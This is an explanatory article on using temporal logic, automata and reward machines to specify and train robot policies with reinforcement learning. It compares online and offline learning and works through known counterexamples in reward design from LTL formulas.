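# Formal methods in reinforcement learning for robot policies: online and offline approaches

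## Robot policies, reinforcement learning and formal specifications

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating exactly what a system must do and for checking or enforcing that it does. Computer scientists developed them for software, and roboticists later used them to construct controllers for robots. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The robot acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have combined the two by using a logical formula to define the task and a learning algorithm to train a neural network to carry it out. Some trained networks come with a proof that they satisfy the formula, but most do not, and much of the subject concerns this difference.

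### Policies, rewards and the trouble with "then"

A policy is a rule that maps what a robot observes to its next action. For example, a warehouse robot might have to visit shelf a, then dock b, and must never enter zone c, where people are working. Its policy turns the current position and sensor readings into wheel commands many times a second. In current robot learning, the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights.

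The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s, a, s′) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The return is the discounted sum of future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps later counts for about 37% of one that arrives at once. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

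Older algorithms such as Q-learning kept a table with an estimated value for each state and action pair. No computer can hold such a table for chess, which has more than 10⁴⁰ legal positions, let alone for a robot whose position and speed vary continuously. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a deep neural network, which generalises from the states the robot has visited to those it has not. The algorithm learns from the consequences of actions, so it needs no equations for how the robot moves.

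It does need a reward, and here the warehouse task causes trouble. Suppose that a hall lies between the shelf and the dock, that the robot starts in the hall, and that the designer attaches a reward r to each place the robot enters. Compare three runs of three moves:

- a, hall, b (the task done properly) has return r(a) + γr(hall) + γ²r(b).
- b, hall, a (the wrong order) has return r(b) + γr(hall) + γ²r(a).
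- a, hall, a (the dock never visited) has return r(a) + γr(hall) + γ²r(a).

The proper run scores higher than the wrong-order run only if r(a) > r(b), and higher than the run that goes back to the shelf only if r(b) > r(a), so no choice of values ranks it above both. (With γ = 1, the proper run and the wrong-order run tie whatever the values are.) Similarly, a policy that depends only on the robot's position cannot, except by chance, turn towards the shelf on the first visit to the hall and towards the dock on the second. Both problems come from a lack of memory, so the state must also record whether the robot has already visited the shelf.

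The same problem arises in other environments. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that, for each of three ways of defining a task, there are environments and tasks that no Markov reward function can capture. It also gives efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward function whenever one exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a Markov reward to express three classes of task: tasks with several objectives, risk-sensitive tasks, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the robot could do as well as what it does. An engineer can often make a particular task expressible by adding the right memory by hand. Temporal logic gives a systematic way to work out which memory a task needs.

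### Labels and linear temporal logic

A specification states precisely, in a logic or as an automaton, which behaviours are acceptable. It uses a small set of atomic propositions, which are statements that are either true or false in a given state, such as a, "the robot is at the shelf", and b, "the robot is at the dock". The labelling function L maps each state s to the set of propositions true in it, so L(s) = {a} at the shelf and L(s) = ∅ in the hall. A run from the hall to the shelf and back through the hall to the dock becomes the sequence ∅, {a}, ∅, {b}, and whether the run satisfies the specification depends only on this sequence.

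In a simulator, the labelling function may be a few lines of code that compare coordinates. *Synthesis for Robots* (Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman, 2018) points out that on a physical robot, a label such as "person detected" can be the output of a classifier. If the classifier errs, the formula is evaluated on labels that don't match what happened.

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed as a specification language in 1977, combines propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), and adds operators for time. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) treats two of these as basic. "Next", X φ, means that φ holds at the next step. "Until", φ₁ U φ₂, means that φ₂ holds at some step, now or later, and that φ₁ holds at every step before it. Two more operators are defined using "until". "Eventually", F φ, is short for true U φ,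 and "always", G φ, is short for ¬F¬φ. Many papers write ◇ for F and □ for G.

The warehouse task then becomes

F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c.

The formula requires the robot to reach the shelf (a) at some point, to be at the dock (b) then or later, and never to enter c. It is precise but may not match what the designer intended. For example, a robot that avoids c and visits the dock, then the shelf, then the dock again satisfies it. To forbid visiting the dock before the shelf, the designer must add (¬b) U a.

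A contrasting task is the endless patrol GF a ∧ GF b. GF a means that at every moment a visit to a still lies ahead, so the robot returns to the shelf infinitely often. GF b requires the same for the dock. The order of the operators matters, since FG a means that the robot eventually reaches the shelf and stays there forever.

An LTL formula describes single runs, so it cannot express a requirement such as "the robot always has an escape route, though it need not take it". Yin, Gao and Yu (2024) give this example in *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* and point to branching-time logics, which can quantify over possible futures.

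### Safety and liveness, finite and infinite

A safety property requires that something never happens, and a liveness property requires that something eventually happens. A finite stretch of behaviour can show that a safety property has been violated, but not that a liveness property has, because the required event could still happen later.

| Formula | Kind | What a finite run can settle |
|---|---|---|
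| G ¬c | safety | It can refute the formula, by entering c, but never confirm it |
| F(a ∧ F b) | liveness, for a goal reached once | It can confirm the formula, but never refute it, since the robot may still get there |
| GF a ∧ GF b | liveness, for goals reached again and again | It can do neither |

The last row matters a good deal for learning, because every training run is finite.

For tasks that end, researchers often use LTLf, which has the same operators as LTL but evaluates them on finite runs. "Always" then means "up to the end of the run" and "eventually" means "by the end of the run", so every completed run either satisfies or violates the warehouse task. The patrol formula GF a ∧ GF b no longer describes a patrol in LTLf. On a finite run, GF a holds exactly when the last state is labelled a, so the formula would require the robot to be at both the shelf and the dock in the last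 state.

Another option is co-safe LTL, a fragment that allows "not" only in front of propositions and excludes "always". Every infinite run that satisfies a co-safe formula has a finite prefix that guarantees satisfaction, however the run continues. The fragment excludes G ¬c but includes (¬c) U (a ∧ ((¬c) U b)), which requires the robot to avoid c until it has finished the delivery and does not restrict it afterwards.

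Neither logic mentions metres or seconds. Signal temporal logic (STL) does: its basic statements compare a real-valued function of the state with a threshold, and its temporal operators carry time intervals. Let d_a, d_b and d_c be the robot's distances in metres from the shelf, the dock and the zone. One STL version of the warehouse task, with times in seconds, is

F_[0,60](d_a ≤ 0.5 ∧ F_[0,60](d_b ≤ 0.5)) ∧ G_[0,120](d_c ≥ 1).

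The robot has one minute to get within half a metre of the shelf and then another minute to get equally close to the dock, and it must stay at least a metre from the zone for two minutes. Nested time limits add up, so a 120-second trajectory is enough to evaluate the whole formula. STL also has a quantitative measure called robustness, the margin by which a trajectory satisfies or violates the formula.

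### Automata

An automaton is a finite machine that reads a run's labels one at a time and keeps track of progress. It has a finite set of states, a starting state, rules for changing state on each label, and some states marked as accepting. Four states suffice for the warehouse task:

- State 0: the robot has not yet visited a.
- State 1: it has visited a and still owes a visit to b.
- State 2: it has visited both in order. This state is accepting.
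- Trap: it has entered c, and nothing can repair that.

The label {a} moves the automaton from state 0 to state 1, {b} moves it from 1 to 2, and {c} moves it from any state to the trap, even after the delivery. All other labels leave its state unchanged. The automaton accepts finite runs that end in state 2. No reward on places could rank the three runs correctly, but the automaton accepts only the proper one, which ends in state 2. The other two end in state 1.

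The automaton's state therefore provides the missing memory. A reward for moving into state 2 distinguishes the right run, as long as the learner observes both the automaton's state and the robot's own. The MDP over these paired states is called the product MDP.

Infinite tasks have no last state, so they need a different acceptance rule. A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite run if the run passes through accepting states infinitely often. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives a three-state example for a patrol of two offices. The automaton moves round a cycle as the robot visits the offices in turn, and passes through its single accepting state once per round. Every LTL formula has an equivalent Büchi automaton, though it may have to be non-deterministic, meaning that one label can allow several moves. STL formulas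 usually have no automaton, as Yin and colleagues note, and methods for STL tend to work directly on the trajectory.

### Specification, synthesis, verification and falsification

Writing a specification as a formula is only the first step, but it can reveal conflicts between rules. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues cite two Singapore driving handbooks. One suggests a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle, and the other forbids crossing a solid double white line. A car that meets a badly parked vehicle beside such a line may be unable to follow both rules. This conflict can go unnoticed in the handbooks for years, but a tool that has to satisfy both formulas will encounter it.

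Given a specification and a model of the robot and its surroundings, synthesis either builds a controller that is correct by construction or shows that none exists. The meaning of "correct" depends on the model. Yin and colleagues distinguish a deterministic model, where one planned path must satisfy the formula, from a non-deterministic one, where every path the environment could cause must satisfy it. If the model assigns probabilities to transitions, as an MDP does, the usual guarantee is that the formula holds with probability at least 1 − ε.

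Verification tries to prove that an existing controller meets its specification. The classic technique, model checking, explores every possible execution of a discrete model and either confirms that they all satisfy the specification or returns a counterexample. Falsification only searches for a run that violates the specification. Finding one is evidence of a bug, at least in the simulator, but failing to find one does not prove that the controller meets the specification, however long the search ran.

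### What formal synthesis achieved before deep learning

Robots were carrying out temporal logic tasks well before neural networks were used for such tasks. Fainekos, Kress-Gazit and Pappas (2005), in *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Mobile Robots*, used model-checking tools to find a discrete plan that satisfies a formula, then translated the plan into continuous motion guaranteed to satisfy the same formula. To find a plan, the engineer gives the model checker the claim that no path accomplishes the task, and the counterexample is a plan.

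In *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) synthesised controllers that respond to what the robot senses instead of following a plan fixed in advance. They treated synthesis as a game in which the environment moves first at every step and the robot must win against any permitted moves. For linear temporal logic (LTL) in general, synthesis takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, so they used a fragment of LTL for which the time grows with the cube of the number of discrete states.

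In one simulated scenario, their robot herded dogs, cats and mice to separate meeting points in a workspace of 35 regions, under ten rules about which animal takes precedence and where each may go. The first draft of the ninth rule contradicted two others, and the algorithm produced no controller until they corrected the rule, whereas a programmer writing the behaviour by hand could easily have left the contradiction in.

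These guarantees depended on strong assumptions. The robot was modelled as a point whose velocity the controller set directly, in a fully known workspace already divided into convex cells. Its sensors gave binary readings that were always correct. The environment also had to satisfy a formula describing its permitted behaviour, and the guarantee no longer held if it did not, for example if someone picked the robot up and put it down elsewhere.

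Later work relaxed several of these conditions, but synthesis still needed a model, usually a discretised one. The number of cells in such a model grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. At ten cells per dimension, a position on the warehouse floor needs 100 cells, while an arm with seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, needs 10¹⁴. The proof also covers only the model. Kress-Gazit and colleagues wrote in their 2018 review that correctness holds at the model's level of abstraction and does not mean that the robot will never fail.

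The first results of *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, a literature survey by Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), show a noticeable increase in the use of synthesis and probabilistic verification.

### Training with a formula and proving it

Deep reinforcement learning does not require a known model, but it also omits the step that produced the proof, so its output is just a set of network weights. Some methods have a theorem showing that the optimal policy for a reward built from the formula is also the policy most likely to satisfy the formula. The theorem applies only to the optimal policy, and a deep network may be far from optimal after a finite amount of training.

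Proving properties of a network after training is possible but takes a lot of computation. Many networks consist of units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and an exact verifier has to consider both cases for each unit. Landers and Doryab note that the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of units, which makes complete verification NP-hard. The policy also runs the network at every time step, so errors and uncertainties in one decision affect the next.

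Test results cannot replace a proof. Suppose the trained warehouse policy satisfies F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c in all 1,000 test runs. If those runs are independent and typical of what the robot will meet, they support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 0.3%. At 1,000 deliveries a day, that could still mean up to about three failures a day, and the estimate no longer applies if the warehouse changes. A proof, as Manganaris and colleagues frame it, covers every trajectory that the policy produces in a given environment from any starting state in a given set. Training on the formula makes runs that satisfy it more likely, but it does not prove that the robot will never enter zone c.

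## Online and offline learning, and why each community turned to formal methods

A formula's use to a learner depends on where the learner's data come from. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) defines online reinforcement learning as learning a policy by interacting with the environment, and offline reinforcement learning as learning a policy from a fixed dataset of trajectories, without any interaction.

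In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) distinguish online from offline learning by how the training data is collected. In classic online learning, the algorithm uses data collected by the current policy πₖ to produce the next policy, πₖ₊₁. Many algorithms also learn from a buffer of all the data that earlier policies collected. This off-policy learning is still online because each new policy adds to the buffer. An offline algorithm learns from a fixed dataset, collected once by a behaviour policy π_β that may be unknown, and the learned policy acts only after training ends.

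Acting in a simulator counts as interaction. *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes online agents as acting in a world that is "either real or simulated". A warehouse robot learns online if it practises in a simulated warehouse and offline if it learns from last year's driving logs.

### Five families of methods

In a survey (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, February 2026), Manganaris and colleagues sort the work on learning with formulas into five families. They class the first two in this table as online and the other three as "primarily offline".

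| Family | What the learner does | What the formula typically does |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free reinforcement learning | Improves a policy from rewards, without a model of the dynamics | Pays the reward, or selects the next subgoal |
| Model-based reinforcement learning | Usually learns a model of the dynamics and plans with it | Sets the planner's objective or constraints |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Infers a reward from demonstrations | Adds memory to the reward, or is itself what the algorithm learns |
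| Behaviour cloning | Copies the demonstrated actions | Adds a term to the training loss, or steers the policy as it generates actions |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Uses recorded rewards to improve on the recorded behaviour | Scores the recorded trajectories |

### The claim about motives

Manganaris and colleagues add that these families largely match different research communities. They say online researchers mostly started from formal synthesis and brought in deep learning where synthesis no longer worked. Synthesis needs a model, so learning helps when the dynamics are unknown, very complex or random, or when the robot cannot observe the full state. It also helps when numerical optimisation is too slow, when a decision depends on a longer and coarser view of the task, and when the robot can satisfy only part of the specification. Offline researchers typically came from robotics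 and deep learning for control. They already had ways to train policies and added formulas to support harder tasks and make the policies safer and more reliable.

The early online work fits this account well. In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues connected reinforcement learning to automata-based techniques, some dating from the 1980s, for verifying probabilistic systems. In 2016, Aksaray and colleagues presented a version of Q-learning for STL at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control, a control theory venue. Calin Belta, who worked on that paper, later co-wrote a review of formal synthesis for controllers. Some model-based work matches individual motives almost exactly. Kapoor and colleagues (2020) learned a predictive model so that a planner could pursue an STL formula without being given the dynamics, and Meng and Fan (2023) replaced a slow optimiser with a network that predicts a suitable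 trajectory in real time.

Reward machines, which are automata whose transitions output rewards, fit this account much less well. Manganaris and colleagues note that they developed independently of the verification-based work. The founding paper, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018, addressed an existing problem in reinforcement learning, rewards that depend on history, which AI planning researchers had also worked on for years. *Do It for HER* (2026), which specifies rewards in a first-order temporal logic, cites reward machines alongside a 2003 comparison of solution methods for decision processes with non-Markovian rewards. Citing them together is weak evidence that reward machines grew out of the planning work, but it points to an origin outside robot synthesis.

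There are exceptions on the offline side too. Zhou and Li (2017), in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, took a loop from program synthesis, in which a verifier returns counterexamples to the learner, and applied it to learning from demonstrations. They wanted safety, as the claim predicts, but they started from formal verification. The same Boston University group later turned to offline reinforcement learning. Guo, Zhou and Li (2024), in *Temporal Logic Specification-Conditioned Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, chose recorded data because trial and error risks unsafe actions during training, and STL because a numerical cost is an awkward way to express a rule such as "stop at the sign, pause, and go only if no other car is there". The formula served the purpose that the claim predicts, but learning offline was also meant to provide part of the safety.

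Several researchers now publish on both online and offline learning. Guo and Li also worked on *SpecRLBench* (Guo, Işik and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for how well specification-guided reinforcement learning generalises. Meng and Fan moved from their model-based planner to policies that imitate recorded data. Manganaris, who had worked on online methods, co-wrote *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models* (Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja, 2026), which steers policies learned by imitation. The claim about motives therefore fairly describes how many lines of work began, but it is a poor guide to what any particular researcher is doing now.

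### Methods that cross the boundary

The classification has its own difficult cases, because a single family can contain both kinds of training.

Inverse reinforcement learning fits the online/offline distinction least neatly. A typical algorithm starts with a candidate reward, computes the best policy for it, compares that policy's behaviour with the demonstrations and revises the reward. The demonstrations are fixed, but computing the policy requires either a model or new experience. Zhou and Li assume known transition probabilities, so their algorithm can compute each policy without new experience. If the dynamics were unknown, the designer could train each policy by trial and error in a simulator, which would be online learning by the definitions above. The label "primarily offline" allows for both versions, but anyone comparing the resources these methods need has to know which one a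 paper uses.

Other methods train offline and then continue online. Manganaris and colleagues classify work by Wang and colleagues (2022 and 2024) as behaviour cloning. In that work, the policy first learns offline to copy overall patterns of movement, and online training then refines it by learning the boundaries between stages of the task. *Efficient Robotic Manipulation Through Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning and Goal-Aware State Information* (2021) also combines offline and online training. The online phase carries the usual risks of interaction, though it may need much less interaction than training from scratch.

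Policies trained entirely in simulation are online by definition, even if the real robot never takes a training step. Such training is common for walking robots. Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, report that researchers typically trained the early four-legged walking policies in simulation and deployed them with no further training. Their survey records how each method uses a simulator separately from its type of algorithm. Simulator use is a better guide to physical risk than the online/offline label, since a crash in a simulator harms nobody. The danger comes at deployment, when the real robot behaves differently from the simulated one. Levine and colleagues see the popularity of training in simulation as a sign of weakness in offline methods. They argue that if recorded data were enough, engineers would often not need to build high-fidelity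 simulators.

Some papers also fit poorly in their family. Cho and Oh (2018) appear under model-based reinforcement learning, and therefore on the online side, but they used a dataset of expert behaviour to learn how far a planner should satisfy each of several prioritised STL formulas.

Parac and colleagues run one method both offline and online. A language model writes a reward machine from a description of the task, and a vision-language model labels each image with the propositions that are true in it. Offline, they label one set of recorded images and reuse it for several tasks. Online, querying the large model at every step would take too much compute, so they train a smaller classifier on its labels to replace it. The reward machine works the same way in both cases, so "online" and "offline" probably describe a training run better than they describe a method.

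### What each paradigm costs

The main drawback of online learning is that the robot must interact with its environment to collect data. Levine and colleagues list robotics among the fields where collecting data is expensive, and autonomous driving among those where it is dangerous. Specifying the task as a formula can increase the interaction needed, because the robot may receive a reward only after completing the whole task. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) attributes the difficulty of learning from formal specifications to these sparse rewards.

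Suppose an untrained warehouse robot moves at random, reaches the shelf in 1% of its runs, and goes on to the dock in 1% of those. It needs 10,000 runs on average to earn its first reward. At a minute per run, that takes about a week of continuous driving, or ten minutes in a simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than real time.

Exploration also conflicts with the safety part of the formula. A learner that can find out about zone c only through a penalty has to enter c first. This does not matter in a simulator, but it is unacceptable in a warehouse with people in the zone.

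Offline learning avoids both costs during training and depends instead on what the data cover. The reason is visible in the probability that a policy π produces a particular trajectory τ:

p_π(τ) = d₀(s₀) ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) P(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

where d₀ is the distribution of starting states. For finite runs, the probability that π satisfies a formula is the sum of p_π(τ) over all the trajectories that satisfy it. An online learner can estimate this sum by running π many times and counting successes. An offline learner has trajectories from π_β, so counting successes measures π_β and not the new policy.

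The gap grows quickly with the length of the task. Suppose π is deterministic and, in each state, π_β picks the same action as π with probability 0.9. A recorded run of 100 steps matches π at every step with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so a log of 10,000 runs would most likely contain none that π could have produced.

Algorithms that learn from single steps do not need a complete matching run, but they face a related problem called distributional shift, in which the learned policy reaches states or chooses actions that are rare or absent in the data. Q-learning, for example, updates its estimates assuming that the robot will next take the action with the highest estimated value. If the data contain no example of an action, the network must extrapolate its value, and choosing the highest estimate tends to select one that is too high. An online learner would try the action and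 correct the estimate, but an offline learner cannot, so the error carries into later updates. Common remedies lower the estimates for unfamiliar actions or keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the offline setting lacks the optimality guarantees available to a learner that can explore freely. This matters especially for formal methods whose theorems cover only the optimal policy, because a fixed dataset may not contain enough information to identify that policy.

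In *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that an offline learner cannot correct its safety violations by trial and error. An experiment by Zhou and Li shows that even safe demonstrations can produce an unsafe policy. They used an 8 × 8 grid in which 20% of moves went in a random direction, and gave an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm 10,000 demonstrations that all reached the goal without touching an unsafe cell. The algorithm learned that the goal was valuable but treated the unsafe cells like their neighbours. The resulting policy had an 82.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps, compared with 24.6% for the expert's policy. When they added a formula that limited this chance to 20%, their method found a policy with a 19.0% chance. The algorithm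 had an exact model of the grid's dynamics, so the original failure came from information missing from the demonstrations.

A formula can supply some information missing from the data. It can mark a region as forbidden even if no demonstration goes near it, and reduce how much of a task the data must cover. In *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026), the demonstrations show individual behaviours and need not contain the longer combinations that a user requests later. But a formula does not describe how the robot moves. If no recorded run crosses a wet ramp, adding G ¬c ("always avoid region c") will not help the learner predict whether the robot will slide into c.

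Manganaris and colleagues judge that offline methods scale more easily to realistic robots because they avoid inefficient trial and error. Their evidence comes mostly from behaviour cloning, including multi-stage manipulation on real robots and navigation with a real four-legged robot. Researchers have tested most of the inverse reinforcement learning methods only in very simple discrete or classic control environments. Researchers have also applied online methods to real robot arms, so the advantage of offline methods is a matter of degree.

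### The offline side since February 2026

Manganaris and colleagues describe offline learning with formulas as the "most recent and shallowest" part of policy learning. They explain that an online learner can receive a formula as feedback in many ways, while combining a formula with a set of demonstrations is more complicated. They found few attempts to apply offline reinforcement learning to a product MDP.

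"Shallowest" already looks somewhat dated for imitation learning. Zoellner and colleagues used STL to guide a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise. In a simulated can-moving task, they cut constraint violations from over 80% for the baseline methods to 4%, and the robot still completed the task every time. *Vision-TL-Action* (2026) generates trajectories from camera images and an STL formula, and *LTLDiff* (2026) uses formulas both to generate demonstrations and to condition the policy that learns from them.

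Researchers have also begun to give temporal logic formulas to vision-language-action models (VLAs), large pre-trained policies that turn camera images and an instruction into robot actions. *Logic-VLA* (2026) conditions a VLA on temporal logic, and *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (2026) proposes temporal logic as a task language for VLAs. *STeP* (2026) applies STL to the related problem of generating actions with vision-language models.

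Offline reinforcement learning in the narrower sense has progressed less. Ansarifard and colleagues add a logic-based loss to transformer policies, but test it in a navigation environment, not on a robot. The survey recommends first training on recorded data that already include rewards and automaton states, and the offline mode of Parac and colleagues' method comes closer to this. *LTLDiff* still describes existing LTLf solutions as rarely compatible with offline learning.

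Online work has also continued, with papers such as *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) and *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026). A handful of papers is too few to tell whether online or offline work is growing faster, and the survey's judgement still seems right for offline reinforcement learning itself.

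## Turning a temporal logic formula into a reward

The automaton for a formula keeps track of what has happened so far, which a reward based only on the robot's location cannot do. Most online methods for LTL translate the formula into an automaton, pair the automaton's state with the environment's, give a reward when the automaton accepts, and run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the paired states. The pairing is routine, but it is much harder to choose an automaton and a reward so that the policy that maximizes reward is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula. An influential early attempt failed to ensure this.

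### The product MDP

Let an MDP have states S, actions A, transition probabilities P, starting state s₀ and labelling function L. Let a deterministic automaton, one that allows exactly one move for each state and label, have states Q, starting state q₀ and transition function δ, so that reading label ℓ in state q takes it to δ(q, ℓ). The product MDP then consists of:

- states (s, q), one for each s in S and q in Q
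- the actions A, unchanged
- the starting state (s₀, δ(q₀, L(s₀)))
- transition probabilities P×((s, q), a, (s′, q′)), equal to P(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)) and to 0 otherwise.

The robot moves as before, and the automaton reads the label of each place the robot enters. In some papers the automaton reads the label of the place the robot leaves, which only delays the automaton by a step. The learner needs neither P nor a stored copy of the product, because after each move it observes s′, evaluates L(s′) and looks up q′.

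For the warehouse task F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c, the four automaton states amount to "a needed", "b needed", "done" and "failed", and δ is a small table:

| Automaton state | Shelf, {a} | Dock, {b} | Hall, ∅ | Zone, {c} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a needed | b needed | a needed | a needed | failed |
| b needed | b needed | done | b needed | failed |
| done | done | done | done | failed |
| failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |

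Four places and four automaton states make 16 pairs, and the robot can reach 11 of them. For example, it can never be in the pair (dock, b needed), because arriving at the dock completes the delivery.

Now suppose that a training run ends on delivery or failure, that delivery pays 1, that γ = 0.9, and that one move takes the robot from the hall to the shelf or the dock. The best return after each of these moves is:

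| Robot in the hall, with | Move to the shelf | Move to the dock |
|---|---|---|
| a needed | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| b needed | 0.81 | 1 |

The better move from the hall depends on the automaton's state. When *a* is needed, going to the shelf earns the reward on the third move, where its discounted value is 0.9² = 0.81, and going to the dock first wastes two moves. When *b* is needed, the dock is one move away.

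### Büchi and Rabin acceptance

Ending the run on delivery works for a task that finishes. The patrol GF a ∧ GF b never finishes, so it needs the Büchi condition, under which the automaton accepts a run that visits accepting states, or takes accepting transitions, infinitely often. A Rabin condition is a list of pairs (Bᵢ, Gᵢ) of "bad" and "good" transitions. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes good transitions infinitely often and bad ones only finitely often.

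Deterministic Büchi automata are the simplest to learn with, but they cannot express every LTL formula. The standard example is FG a, "eventually stay at the shelf forever". Suppose a deterministic Büchi automaton for this formula existed. After any finite sequence of labels, reading {a} repeatedly must eventually trigger an accepting transition. We can therefore build a run that repeats {a} until an accepting transition occurs, inserts one empty label, and continues this pattern forever. The automaton accepts this run even though the robot leaves the shelf infinitely often, which is a contradiction. A Rabin automaton handles the formula with a single pair, in which every transition that reads {a} is good and every other transition is bad. Deterministic Rabin automata exist for all LTL formulas.

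### Rewards from Rabin pairs, and a counterexample

In *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) started from Rabin automata. For each of the automaton's acceptance pairs, they defined a separate reward on the product of the Markov decision process and the automaton: positive in good states, negative in bad ones and zero elsewhere. They then trained one policy per pair and checked which policies satisfied the formula. They stated a theorem that if any policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then there is a pair for which every optimal policy also does, provided the penalty is large enough and the discount factor is close enough to 1.

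They tried this on a 5 × 5 grid with the formula GF A ∧ GF B ∧ G ¬C. An "upper right" action moved the robot right or up with probability 0.4 each and otherwise left it in place. The product had 150 states and one Rabin pair, with rewards of +500 and −500. After 600 trials of 200 random steps, the learned policy kept returning to A and B and avoided C, and in at least one cell its action depended on the automaton's state.

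The theorem is false in general. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, gave a counterexample with four cells in a square. The robot has two actions. "Rest" keeps it in place, and "go" moves it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The starting cell has no label, one of its neighbours has the label g₀ and the other g₁, and the cell diagonally opposite has the label b. The formula is

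(FG g₀ ∨ FG g₁) ∧ G ¬b,

so the robot must settle in either neighbour and never enter b. This is easy: go once, then rest wherever that leads. The policy succeeds with probability 1.

The Rabin automaton has two pairs, one for settling in each neighbour. Take the pair for the neighbour in the starting cell's row, and let v be the best chance of settling there. The first "go" reaches it with probability p. Otherwise the robot lands in the column neighbour, where resting means taking a bad transition of this pair at every step, so the reward favours going again. That leads back to the start with probability 1 − p and into b with probability p. Hence

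v = p + (1 − p)² v, which gives v = 1/(2 − p).

The same calculation for the other pair gives 1/(1 + p). With p = 1/2, both values are 2/3, so a policy that is optimal for either reward enters the forbidden cell in a third of its runs. Raising the penalty does not help, because it also applies to staying in the "wrong" neighbour. The proof by Sadigh and colleagues relied on a proposition, stated without a full argument, that a single pair covers every set of states in which a successful policy can settle. In this example, however, the successful policy needs one pair in some runs and the other pair in the rest.

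Hahn and colleagues found another fault that appears even with a Büchi condition, where there is no pair to choose. Suppose one policy is certain to take an accepting transition every ten steps, while another takes one at every step in half of its runs and none in the other half. The first satisfies the condition with probability 1 and the second with probability 1/2, but a reward of 1 per accepting transition averages 0.1 per step for the first and 0.5 for the second. In a small grid they built with the formula G ¬b ∧ GF g, a safe strategy satisfies the formula with probability 1, but a risky strategy earns the highest average reward once its chance of success exceeds 1/2.

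These examples prove that a designer cannot in general choose one Rabin pair in advance, and that giving a fixed reward for each acceptance encourages frequent acceptance when the formula requires acceptance with certainty. They do not invalidate the product MDP.

### Automata that leave a choice open

A Büchi condition removes the problem of choosing an accepting pair, but the automaton must then be non-deterministic for formulas such as FG a. In the product, the learner chooses among the automaton's possible transitions, so each action becomes a combination (a, q′) of a robot action a and a permitted next automaton state q′.

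The learner has to resolve the automaton's choices before it sees the future. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difficulty with an automaton that reads an infinite sequence of the letters a and b and has to predict each next letter correctly to accept. Some series of predictions is correct for any given sequence, so the automaton accepts every sequence. But if a fair coin generates the letters, the chance of predicting n of them correctly is 1/2ⁿ, which tends to zero. Every run therefore satisfies the specification, yet no policy in the product of the MDP and the automaton has any chance of acceptance.

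The paper calls an automaton "good for MDPs" if, in every finite MDP, the best probability of acceptance in the product equals the best probability of satisfying the specification. Deterministic automata have this property, and so do suitably constructed limit-deterministic Büchi automata. The latter have an initial part and a final part, which contains all the accepting transitions and allows no further choices. The learner decides when to jump from the initial part to the final part and which state to jump to.

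For FG a, the initial part is a single state that ignores all labels. The final part is a state that takes an accepting transition on every {a} and rejects on anything else. The jump is a guess that the robot will stay at the shelf from now on. A policy can wait until the robot has parked there before guessing. Waiting doesn't affect acceptance, which depends only on what happens infinitely often. In the coin example, by contrast, the learner had to guess again at every step.

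Two automata can both be good for MDPs yet differ in how easily a learner can learn with them. Early in training the learner chooses at random, so it will rarely be rewarded for good behaviour if the automaton offers many options or gives no further reward after a premature jump. Hahn and colleagues therefore constructed "slim" automata with at most two options per label. In one test with five "eventually always" conditions, the learner found the optimal policy with a 275-state slim automaton but failed with a 7-state limit-deterministic one under the same training settings. In another test, adding one state made learning reliable, because the automaton then allowed the jump only after the required label had appeared twice in a row. On a simulated cart-pole, where a cart balances a pole, they found that a neural network learned at different rates with each of three automata for the same formula.

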